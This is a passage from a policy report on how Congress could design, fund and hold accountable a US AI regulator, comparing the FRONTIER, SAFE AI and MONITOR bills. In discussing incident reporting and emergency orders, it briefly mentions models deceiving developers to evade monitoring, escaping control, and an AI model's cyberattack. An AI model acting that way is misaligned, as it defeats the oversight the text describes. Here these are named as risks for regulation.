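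Congress also needs to state plainly any unusual power it gives a commission. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim an extraordinary power over the economy. If Congress wanted a commission to license models, it would be unwise to rely on a general phrase about safety.

Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that helped to end the FCC's net neutrality rules, judges do not have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. If a law covered "frontier models" without defining them, and the commission applied it to a small developer, a judge would decide what the phrase meant. If the law instead told the commission to set a threshold and update it as training methods changed, the judge would ask only whether the commission had stayed within its authority and properly explained its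 decision. Congress therefore has a reason to delegate explicitly, though *Consumers' Research* requires it to set some limits when it does.

### When does a fine need a jury?

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases about money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court applied it to the fines the SEC imposed in-house for fraud. The Court reasoned that a fine, like some damages in ordinary lawsuits, is a punishment, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that juries have judged for centuries. An AI commission that wanted to fine a developer for lying about its safety tests would face the same objection.

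The FCC's own fines survived a similar challenge. In 2024 it ordered four mobile phone companies to pay nearly $200 million between them for failing to protect data about their customers' locations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the procedure on 4 June 2026 by eight votes to one, because an FCC fine does not bind anyone until a court enforces it. An AI commission could follow the same steps:

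1. The commission tells a developer what it is suspected of and gives it a chance to reply.
2. The commission issues an order stating the fine. The developer can pay and appeal to a court without a jury, or simply refuse to pay.
3. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and must prove the case to a jury that owes no deference to the commission's findings.

By statute, the FCC may not use an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. A licensing commission with the same rule could not use a developer's pending trial over a fine as a reason to reject its next model.

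The procedure also gives the Justice Department a say in every contested fine, and the department might decline to sue. Congress could let the commission bring its own lawsuits instead, but the president could still dismiss the commissioners who brought them.

The commission's most important power, ordering the withdrawal of a dangerous model, would probably not require a jury, because such an order aims to prevent harm and does not demand money. It is less clear whether fines for breaking a technical testing rule would require one, because the rule has no close equivalent in eighteenth-century lawsuits but the fine still punishes. Using the FCC's procedure would avoid that dispute.

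### How much power can a private body have?

Plans for a FINRA for AI depend on how much government power a private body may use. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, through a fast-track procedure. Because brokers have to belong to FINRA, expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that expulsion without prior SEC review probably gave FINRA too much unsupervised power, and barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect most of FINRA's work. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

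A private body could therefore probably examine AI developers and propose penalties, but a government agency should review any order shutting a developer out of the market before the order takes effect. *Consumers' Research* supports the same division of work. The justices allowed a private company to help run the FCC's subsidy fund and estimate how much money the fund needs because the FCC makes the final decision.

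Congress cannot solve the problem by calling a body private. In 2002 it created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and declared that the board was not a government agency. But in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down the extra layer of protection against removal that kept its members two steps from the president's control.

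Together with *Slaughter*, these decisions make it hard to avoid presidential control by using a private body. Gadinis's board would be most independent of the president while its standards were voluntary. If Congress made them compulsory, an official who answers to the president would probably need final authority over them.

### Does licensing a model restrict speech?

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially skeptical of laws that require official permission to publish. The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing an AI model counts as publishing.

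The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed with him that the source code was speech, and held that the licensing system was unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no supervision by a court. The full court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore not binding, but it is still a warning to Congress about licensing systems with those flaws.

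A model's weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's code. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Courts have also let the government regulate code for what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was partly speech.

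Developers can also argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, because choosing what a model outputs resembles editing a newspaper and users have a right to receive the answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech. Other judges may disagree, so a commission would face less legal risk if it tested models for dangerous abilities and did not regulate the opinions in their answers.

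If a court treated a licence to release a model as a restriction on speech, it might demand the safeguards that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Poulos would put the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense for a dangerous product but would be hard to defend under *Freedman*. The legal risk is greatest when a developer wants to publish its weights, which is also when checking a model beforehand is most useful.

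### What Congress can still create

The possibilities run roughly from the most certain to the least.

- An AI regulator, with one head or several, whom the president can dismiss at will. This is clearly lawful.
- Fixed, staggered terms and Senate confirmation for its members. These are lawful too, but without protection from dismissal a term only sets the longest time that someone can serve.
- Fines on the FCC's pattern, with a jury trial for developers that refuse to pay. This is close to certain after the vote of eight to one in June 2026.
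- Binding rules against risks that Congress names. These are very likely to survive if the law also says what the commission may decide for itself.
- An independent office that investigates developers and reports to Congress. This is likely to be lawful, though it might lose that status if Congress let it issue binding orders.
- A private standards body whose rules and penalties a government agency can overturn. This is likely to be lawful for most purposes, but not if the body can expel a developer before the agency reviews the case.
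- A limit on the number of commissioners from one party. Such limits are common, and *Slaughter* did not strike them down, but a president could now challenge them with more confidence.
- A licence for models that stay on the developer's own servers. This is probably lawful if Congress authorises it clearly and the tests concern dangerous abilities.
- A licence to publish a model's weights. The outcome is uncertain, and short deadlines with quick access to a court would improve its chances.
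- A specialised court for AI disputes whose judges the president cannot freely dismiss. The justices expressly left open whether Congress may protect the judges of similar bodies, such as the Tax Court.
- A commission that writes and enforces rules while its members have for-cause protection. A court would very probably strike the protection down.

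## How would the commission be composed, funded and held to account?

Sunstein published his plan for an AI Regulatory Commission on 11 September 2026 as 16 short notes, which he called "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". He proposes five members, including a chair. Courts would review the commission's rules and penalties, and "probably" its emergency orders. The commission might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in a classified and a public version, and might have to weigh costs against benefits when it made rules.

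He says it is unclear whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. He does not discuss term lengths, party balance, staffing or conflicts of interest.

Poulos proposes two things that Sunstein leaves open: the most powerful models would need approval from his Artificial Intelligence Authority before release, and a special tax would fund the Authority. Commissioners with fixed, staggered terms would lead it, though he does not say how many or for how long. Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews draft rules, suggests that in some cases the commission should consult the president's budget director and the secretaries of defense and state. Poulos would instead keep the budget office out of the Authority's decisions and let the Authority bring its own lawsuits.

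Poulos proposes a much wider remit, covering civil rights, elections, health, labour, the environment and market concentration as well as frontier models. Existing regulators would stay in place, and the Authority would coordinate with them through binding agreements. Even so, it would have to hire experts on rent-setting software as well as on pathogens, and many more industries would have a reason to lobby it.

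### Choosing the members

Five members are enough for useful disagreement, and with a quorum of three the commission could still act with two seats vacant. A three-member commission would decide faster, but fewer vacancies would stop it from working. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 also generally bars commissioners from discussing business outside an announced meeting if enough of them are taking part to make a decision. If two members made a quorum, no two could talk a problem through in private. Seven members would bring in more kinds of knowledge, but presidents and the Senate already struggle to fill five seats at the FCC.

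Long vacancies can leave a commission unable to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. Congress could let members stay until someone replaces them, but a president who liked the current members could then keep them by not nominating anyone. Congress could also let the chair issue emergency orders while the commission lacked a quorum. That would keep the most urgent power available, but it would give that power to one person whom the president chose.

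Long terms make it harder for one president to appoint every commissioner. The Federal Reserve's governors serve 14-year terms, but an AI commissioner appointed in 2027 for her knowledge of current models would still be regulating in 2041, when that knowledge would probably be out of date. Five or six years is a reasonable compromise. Congress might also forbid reappointment, so that commissioners had no reason to please the president in the hope of another term, but the commission would then lose experienced members sooner.

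A limit on how many commissioners can come from one party is meant to stop that party from running the agency alone. The Federal Election Commission has the strictest version, with six seats, no more than three members from one party, and four votes needed for most important actions. This prevents either party from using the agency against the other, but the commission often deadlocks on whether to enforce the law. On an AI commission, a tie would usually favour the developer, because the model would stay on sale. A five-member commission with a limit of three per party can avoid such ties, but three members from the same party can make decisions without the other two.

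The FCC's statute does not require any commissioner to understand radio. But when Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, it required exactly two of the five members to be current or former certified accountants. This guarantees some expertise and prevents accountants from holding a majority. An AI law could similarly require two members with experience of building or testing advanced models, and limit how many members had recently worked for a developer. Finding experienced members within that limit would be difficult, because a large share of the people who know how frontier models are trained have worked for the companies that train them.

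### Staff, clearances and computing power

The FCC budgeted $297.1 million in 2026 for the pay and benefits of its 1,287 fee-funded staff, or about $231,000 each. If good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, 200 of them would take nearly half of the FCC's fee income. Congress has let the SEC and the bank regulators pay more than ordinary agencies, but far less than $1 million. Paying a few specialists more also causes resentment among their colleagues and is easy to attack in budget hearings.

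*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, suggests that the government could get around the pay scales by employing testers through a national laboratory, which has special hiring and pay powers. Nguyen and colleagues propose building a profession of evaluators by offering stable careers, and scholarships in return for public service. That would take years, but the commission would need people at once.

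Commissioners and many of their staff would need security clearances to read intelligence about how hostile states use AI. Clearances can take months, and they exclude most of the foreign researchers on whom the field depends. They also give the president another way to control the commission. Courts have mostly refused to second-guess individual clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, so a president could block an unwelcome commissioner from reading the evidence without removing her from office. Congress could let the commission grant its own clearances, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, but the intelligence agencies would still decide which of their reports to share.

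The commission would also have to decide whose computers run the tests. If it tested a model on the developer's machines, the developer might see the questions and train its next model to answer them. Copying the weights to a government data centre would solve that problem, but the centre would be expensive and a target for foreign spies. A cheaper option is a sealed testing environment at the developer that only the commission can unlock. The commission would then need engineers good enough to check that the model being tested was the one customers use. Whichever method it used, a commission with legal powers should have a statutory right of access, which is stronger than the agreements that Nguyen and her co-authors propose.

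### Appropriation, fees or a levy

Annual appropriations give elected politicians the most control over an agency, but they also give its opponents a chance every year to underfund it. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, judges CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. A House discussion draft released in June would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). LawAI describes this as an authorisation, in which case Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

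A regulator with too little money may be unable to use its legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI and noted that developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

Fees move the cost from taxpayers to the industry. The FCC spreads its fees widely. For fiscal 2026 it planned to collect about $122.7 million from interstate telephone companies, $98 million from mobile carriers and $68.4 million from cable operators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Spend About $400 Million to Fund Agency in Fiscal 2026* (2026). No group pays as much as a third of the total. An AI commission might depend on two or three companies for most of its income. Those companies could not lawfully refuse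 to pay, but they could lobby Congress to lower the total.

A levy would make the commission's funding more independent of Congress, because the law would fix a rate and the money would arrive without an annual vote. Poulos would tax developers, frontier computing power, and the energy and water that data centres consume, and give any surplus to the public, for instance as a basic income. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld funding without an annual vote for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But without that vote, Congress would lose its easiest way of correcting an agency that goes wrong.

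Under a levy on revenue, the commission would also lose income whenever it kept a profitable model off the market. It could reduce this problem by budgeting as FINRA does. According to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), FINRA aims to hold reserves of at least a year's spending, returns excess fees to members, and leaves fines out of its budget planning so that it never needs them to pay its bills. For an AI commission, Congress could set the budget first, and the commission could then calculate the levy rate that would raise it. Fines could go to the Treasury.

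### How large would the levy have to be?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the leading developers whose revenue is easiest to isolate, because Google and Meta earn most of theirs from other businesses. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), up from about $6.7 billion in the second (the Chinese financial site 金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

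The example rests on these assumptions:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI pay the whole cost, and nobody else contributes.
2. Annual revenue is four times the third-quarter figure, or $108 billion for the two companies together. As a more cautious alternative, it is twice the total for the second and third quarters, or $90.6 billion.
3. The levy applies at one rate to all revenue, as each company reports it, and does not change how much they sell.
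4. The commission costs the same to run as the FCC or FINRA did in their 2026 budgets, with no extra start-up costs.
5. The FCC's budget means the $416.1 million it collects in fees, without its auction programme. FINRA's means all planned spending of $1,458.3 million, including new technology and some one-off costs.

| Budget to be matched | Yearly cost | Share of $108 billion | Share of $90.6 billion |
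|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI under the House draft | $100 million | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| FCC, paid from fees | $416.1 million | 0.39% | 0.46% |
| FCC with its auction programme | $548.8 million | 0.51% | 0.61% |
| FINRA, all planned spending | $1,458.3 million | 1.35% | 1.61% |

On the higher revenue figure, a body the size of the FCC would cost Anthropic about $262 million a year and OpenAI about $154 million. One the size of FINRA would cost them about $918 million and $540 million. These are small shares of revenue, but both companies made operating losses in the third quarter. Quarterly payments for a FINRA-sized body would have increased Anthropic's $567 million loss by about 40 per cent and OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss by about 1 per cent.

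The split between Anthropic and OpenAI is less fair than it looks. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so Anthropic would pay more on the same amount of business. Congress would have to define revenue for the charge and find a way to include Google, whose contribution would lower the rate for everyone else. A charge on the computing power used for training would avoid both accounting problems, though a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power would pay less.

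The FCC's budget is a fair guide to what a medium-sized regulator costs. The FTC asked for almost the same amount for 2027, $426.7 million, along with 1,183 staff, in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). Whether an AI commission needs that much depends mainly on how many models it tests itself. It would have far fewer companies to watch than the FCC, but each of its specialists would cost more.

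### Meetings, jobs and shares

Lobbyists do much of their work in private meetings. In most FCC rulemakings, anyone may argue a case to a commissioner in person but must then file a summary of this *ex parte* (one-sided) contact in the public record, usually within two business days. An AI commission could copy the rule and publish every submission in an open docket, with identity checks to reduce fake comments like those that flooded the FCC in 2017. Disclosure lets a rival or a safety group answer an argument before the vote. It may also discourage a developer from reporting concerns about its own model, so reports of danger should go through a separate, confidential channel.

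The FCC's record of commissioners leaving for the industry supports limits on later employment. Federal law already bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they supervised. ARI would restrict moves between examiner and developer jobs and rotate examination teams so that nobody spent years getting comfortable with one company. Every such restriction makes recruiting harder. A two-year ban might cost an engineer $2 million in pay, and the commission might have to pay part of her salary during the ban to hire her.

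Share ownership would be harder to regulate than it was for radio, because AI developers pay many employees partly in shares. The FCC's ban on significant holdings is easiest to apply when shares trade on a stock market. OpenAI has put off any listing until at least 2027, so a recruit from there might have trouble selling. Officials who must sell can already postpone the tax on their gains by reinvesting in government bonds or broad investment funds. A commissioner could instead keep the shares and stay out of decisions about the company, but nearly every testing rule would affect OpenAI, and a commissioner who couldn't vote on those rules would be of little use.

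Whistleblowers can tell the commission what a developer has left out. ARI would protect employees who disclose violations and let their reports trigger an examination. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Similar payments would help offset the shares an AI employee might lose by speaking up, but would also attract weak claims that staff would have to investigate. The commission's own staff also need protection, and a way to report to its inspector general and to Congress if their superiors suppress a bad test result.

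### Congress, the courts, the inspector general and the states

Congress can question commissioners, refuse to confirm them, cut their budget and change their statute. It can also overturn a new rule by a simple majority of both houses if the president signs the resolution. Congress did this in 2017 to the FCC's privacy rules for internet providers, five months after the agency adopted them, and the law then barred the FCC from issuing substantially the same rules again. This power helps hold a commission accountable, but it also makes spending years on a rule risky, because the next Congress can quickly overturn it.

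Court review works best when the commission has to publish its reasons, because judges can then compare them with the evidence. Review usually takes far too long for an emergency, so ARI proposes letting a senior official halt a dangerous model at once, with an order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force for a fixed period while the court considered the case quickly, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to bring its evidence against Fable 5 to a judge by Monday 15 June. The controls lasted until 30 June without any court ruling.

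A judge with only a few days to study a model might defer to the government or let a dangerous system back online. The law could reduce the first risk by requiring a majority of commissioners to confirm the order within the same 72 hours, which would add some deliberation without delaying the initial halt.

An inspector general looks for waste, misconduct and political interference inside an agency. The FCC's inspector general has 60 staff and a budget of $13.5 million in 2026. The 2027 budget request would cut that budget by 19 per cent, while cutting the agency's total fee-funded budget by 4 per cent. This shows how vulnerable an inspector general is when it depends on the agency it oversees for its budget request. An AI commission's inspector general would need a protected share of the levy and technical staff who could rerun a test.

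States have a claim to be heard because a federal commission might displace their own laws, and because their hospitals and power grids would suffer in an attack. The FCC already has a joint board of its own members, state utility commissioners and a consumer advocate that recommends telephone subsidy policy, though the FCC makes the final decision. A similar board could see incident reports and propose safety standards, but making a rule would take months longer. ARI and Poulos would go further and let states set stricter requirements than the federal ones. This would protect the public if the commission were passive, but developers would face differing state rules, which they most want a federal law to remove.

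ARI would also end the whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and would have the Government Accountability Office review each part beforehand. A sunset forces lawmakers to consider whether an agency still makes sense, which is valuable for a technology that changes this fast. It also lets opponents abolish the regulator by blocking a single bill. The FCC lost its power to auction spectrum for more than two years when Congress let the authority lapse in March 2023, although hardly anyone wanted auctions to end. By contrast, when the authorisation of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission ran out in 2013, the agency kept working because its powers were permanent and Congress continued to fund it. For an AI commission, a compulsory review that left the agency running if Congress failed to act would be safer than automatic abolition.

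### Reviewing secret evidence

Much of what the commission learned would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that make a model help with a pathogen. Other material would be valuable to competitors. ARI would keep developers' quarterly reports on automated AI research confidential, require public summaries of the parts about safety and oversight, and have the government publish a combined report each year. Outsiders could then examine some of the information, but a combined report can obscure one company's bad behavior.

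Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The June executive order set up classified tests of frontier models, but according to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the tests lack outside experts equipped to catch errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name federally funded research centres to assess the tests. These centres have staff with security clearances and don't sell models, though they get much of their money from the government. Nguyen and her co-authors also worry that officials will classify more and more unless the limits are clear from the start. They would let a small group of intelligence officers advise on threats but not write the tests.

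A developer has to know enough about the case against it to reply. A federal appeals court set a useful minimum in 2014, after President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property. Congress could let the developer choose a lawyer with a security clearance to see the classified evidence, but she could not show it to her client. That would make the defense harder, because only the client's engineers may know why a test result is wrong, so giving security clearances to a few of them would help.

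The government can sometimes make its case without secret evidence. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it relied on the public record and ignored the classified material the government had filed. An AI law could require the commission to rely on public evidence wherever possible, and to explain publicly what kind of danger it had found even if it withheld the details.

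The closest model for broader review is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members have clearances and examine counter-terrorism programmes. In January 2014 it published a report on the secret bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The board described the programme in enough detail for the public to debate it, and concluded that it had no sound basis in law. Congress ended the programme the following year. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

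An AI commission could combine several of these checks. It might publish a short account of each decision immediately and the full record after two years, unless the inspector general agreed that releasing it would still be dangerous. The congressional intelligence committees could see everything in the meantime. Delayed publication would come too late to help a developer affected by an error, but it would give officials a reason to be careful, since they would know that outsiders would eventually read the record.

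### What can replace protection from dismissal?

Since *Trump v. Slaughter* probably rules out for-cause removal, supporters of an independent commission need substitutes. Several have already had a severe test.

Fixed terms and party limits did little by themselves to protect commissioners from dismissal. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four years before Hanson's term ended, even though that commission's work is about as technical as an AI regulator's would be. The custom that had discouraged such dismissals for decades broke down within a few months.

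Making the president explain a dismissal has not worked much better. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give notice and remove them again a month later. A similar clause for AI commissioners would not protect their jobs, though it might embarrass a president, much like the public promise that Sunstein suggests.

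Funding an agency outside the annual budget protects it more from Congress than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve when its director requests it, up to a legal limit. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the staff to stop most of their work and declined to request the next instalment. Congress then nearly halved the limit in July. With an automatic levy, no official would have to request the money, but the president's appointees could still decline to spend it on inspections.

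The best results have come from courts enforcing standards written into law. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation did not match the evidence. The president's power to dismiss the commerce secretary at will did not affect the outcome. If a statute specified which dangers an AI commission must test for, and required it to publish findings before any approval, judges would have similar standards to enforce. The statute would help much less if the commission stopped testing.

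State regulators can act in that situation, as California did when it kept its own net neutrality law after the FCC repealed the federal rules. A president also cannot dismiss a state official. Of the four substitutes that Poulos names, binding standards and state regulators therefore have better records than staggered terms and dedicated funding. Congress could still weaken both by writing vague standards or pre-empting state laws.

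## What could the regulator require of a developer?

A regulator's powers could range from making a developer register to switching off its model. In late 2026, members of Congress published three detailed proposals that combine these powers in different ways: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department rather than in an independent commission. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time.

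### From registration to shutdown

Registration, the mildest power, requires a developer to tell the government that it has trained, or has started to train, a model above a legal threshold. Most other powers depend on this one, because officials can't inspect a developer they don't know about. The threshold has to be easy to measure, and officials need to be able to raise or lower it. The original July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) let officials raise the threshold of 10^26 computing operations but not lower it. If someone learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth as many operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

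Under a disclosure requirement, developers also have to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. This works only if the law sets out what these documents must contain at a minimum and some readers know enough to notice what is missing. The July bill would also have made large developers publish a justification for any significant change to their frameworks within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause would probably have counted as a significant change. The company would have had to publish its reasons, but it could still have dropped the commitments.

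Developers should have to report incidents by a short deadline, and the definition of an incident should include near misses. The July bill listed stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A developer can report deception only if it detects it, and managers may prefer not to look too hard. Employees are a useful check on that, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

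Auditors can check whether a company followed its own framework, or judge whether the framework was good enough. Checking compliance is fairly easy, but judging adequacy requires an agreed standard and auditors who understand frontier models. Such auditors are scarce. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning what the job involves. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, says he expects a competitive market of verifiers to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules could. But verifiers who compete for developers' business may be lenient to win it, as credit-rating agencies were before 2008.

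Government testing avoids that problem because officials choose and run the tests. It requires skilled staff, secure computers and access to the model that customers will use. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that only about five frontier developers exist, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. The team could work for the Energy Department instead of the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing before release under the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department already runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

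Embedded evaluators work inside the company all year, as bank examiners do, so they can also watch how employees use a model before its release. They need wide access to internal systems, protection against becoming too friendly with the people they watch, and a superior who will act on bad news. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank lacked such a superior.

The regulator can issue a corrective order requiring a developer to fix a particular weakness by a deadline, for instance by strengthening a filter or storing weights more securely. How well the order works depends on the standard behind it, because the developer will ask which rule it has broken. The penalty for ignoring the order also has to cost the developer more than the repair would.

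If a developer needs the regulator's approval to release a model, the model stays off the market until officials agree, whereas a power to block lets it go on sale unless they stop it. An approval system therefore needs a clear standard for approval, a deadline for officials and a quick appeal, or an understaffed office could hold up a safe model for months.

A regulator could limit development before there is anything to release. It might cap the computing power a company uses, restrict how quickly its models improve, or require people to supervise AI systems that do AI research. To enforce such a limit, officials would need access to the company's internal work and a reliable measure of progress. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving only because Anthropic gave it private data. Developers would be less eager to share data that might trigger a cap.

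Finally, the government could order an emergency shutdown. House members proposed this power in July 2026 after a cyberattack by an OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A shutdown order needs someone who can decide within hours, a test for how much danger justifies it, and an expiry date. A developer that has already published the model's weights can't comply. This is the harshest of these powers, but some people who oppose licensing accept it because the government would rarely use it.

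### Why the Commerce Department?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three proposals. Under each one, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

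The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have explained why they want outside checks on developers, but not why they chose this department. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her argument supports having some kind of regulator, which could equally well be a commission.

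The most likely reason is that CAISI is already in the Commerce Department, and enlarging it would be quicker than waiting for the Senate to confirm five commissioners. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commission would probably give the public little extra protection from a president who wanted a model approved.

Giving this power to the Commerce Department would still create a conflict of interest, because the department promotes American business. The official deciding whether to block a model would also be responsible for helping its developer sell abroad. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because of a similar conflict. The agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors, and Congress gave the regulation to a separate commission.

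A secretary also decides alone. Nobody in the department has a vote and a right to publish a dissent, as Anna Gomez does at the FCC. If Howard Lutnick, who sent the Fable 5 letter, were still in office when a bill passed, he would be the first to hold the power to block models.

The three proposals differ most in who tests the models and what happens to a model that nobody has approved.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
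|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| **Safety standard** | No binding federal standard | Set by the government | Whatever a model must meet to win approval |
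| **How the government stops a release** | It has to block the model | It has to block the model, which must also meet the standard | It withholds approval |
| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July version is the most detailed public description of how the system would work.

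The proposal sorted developers into three tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a frontier developer and had to publish a report on each new model. A frontier developer was also a large developer if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers had to publish a safety framework and have an annual audit. A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, and also had to hire an independent verification organisation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times the $5 billion threshold.

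The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends these tiers as a way to spare small innovators unnecessary red tape. But the framework and audit requirements would have covered only developers that met both the revenue and the spending tests. A start-up that spent $10 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would have been exempt, although its model could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

The verification organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which the bill defined as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The bill gave no method for comparing the two, such as weighing a faster cure for a disease against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic. Each organisation would propose its own tests and measures when it applied for a government licence, so two organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without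 breaking any rule.

The bill gave verification organisations a reason to be careful, because it required the government to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions. The exception was when the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. An organisation that wanted to keep its licence would therefore write down every doubt, and a developer might struggle to tell the serious warnings from those written to protect the licence.

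The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it still relies on these organisations and sets no binding federal safety standard. Supporters would say that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard, but the bill leaves private firms to decide how much risk the public should bear.

The July bill's strongest power was the emergency order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill used California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident also had to involve a model helping with weapons, acting in certain criminal ways without human oversight, or escaping control.

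The word "imminent" would have led to disputes in court. The bill defined an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A secretary could argue that any serious risk that exists today is present, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster itself is close, because otherwise the word would add nothing.

The bill did not count the danger from information that people could easily find elsewhere, but its definition of "elsewhere" excluded other AI models of the same general kind. That definition would have weakened Anthropic's defence in the Fable 5 dispute that eight other models could do the same task.

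According to the summary, these orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it much harder to use an export-control letter for the same purpose. Under one of these orders, the developer would have received written reasons, conditions for lifting the order, and a hearing at which the secretary had to justify it. Officials could still have tried to avoid the clause by citing a different danger, such as foreign spying.

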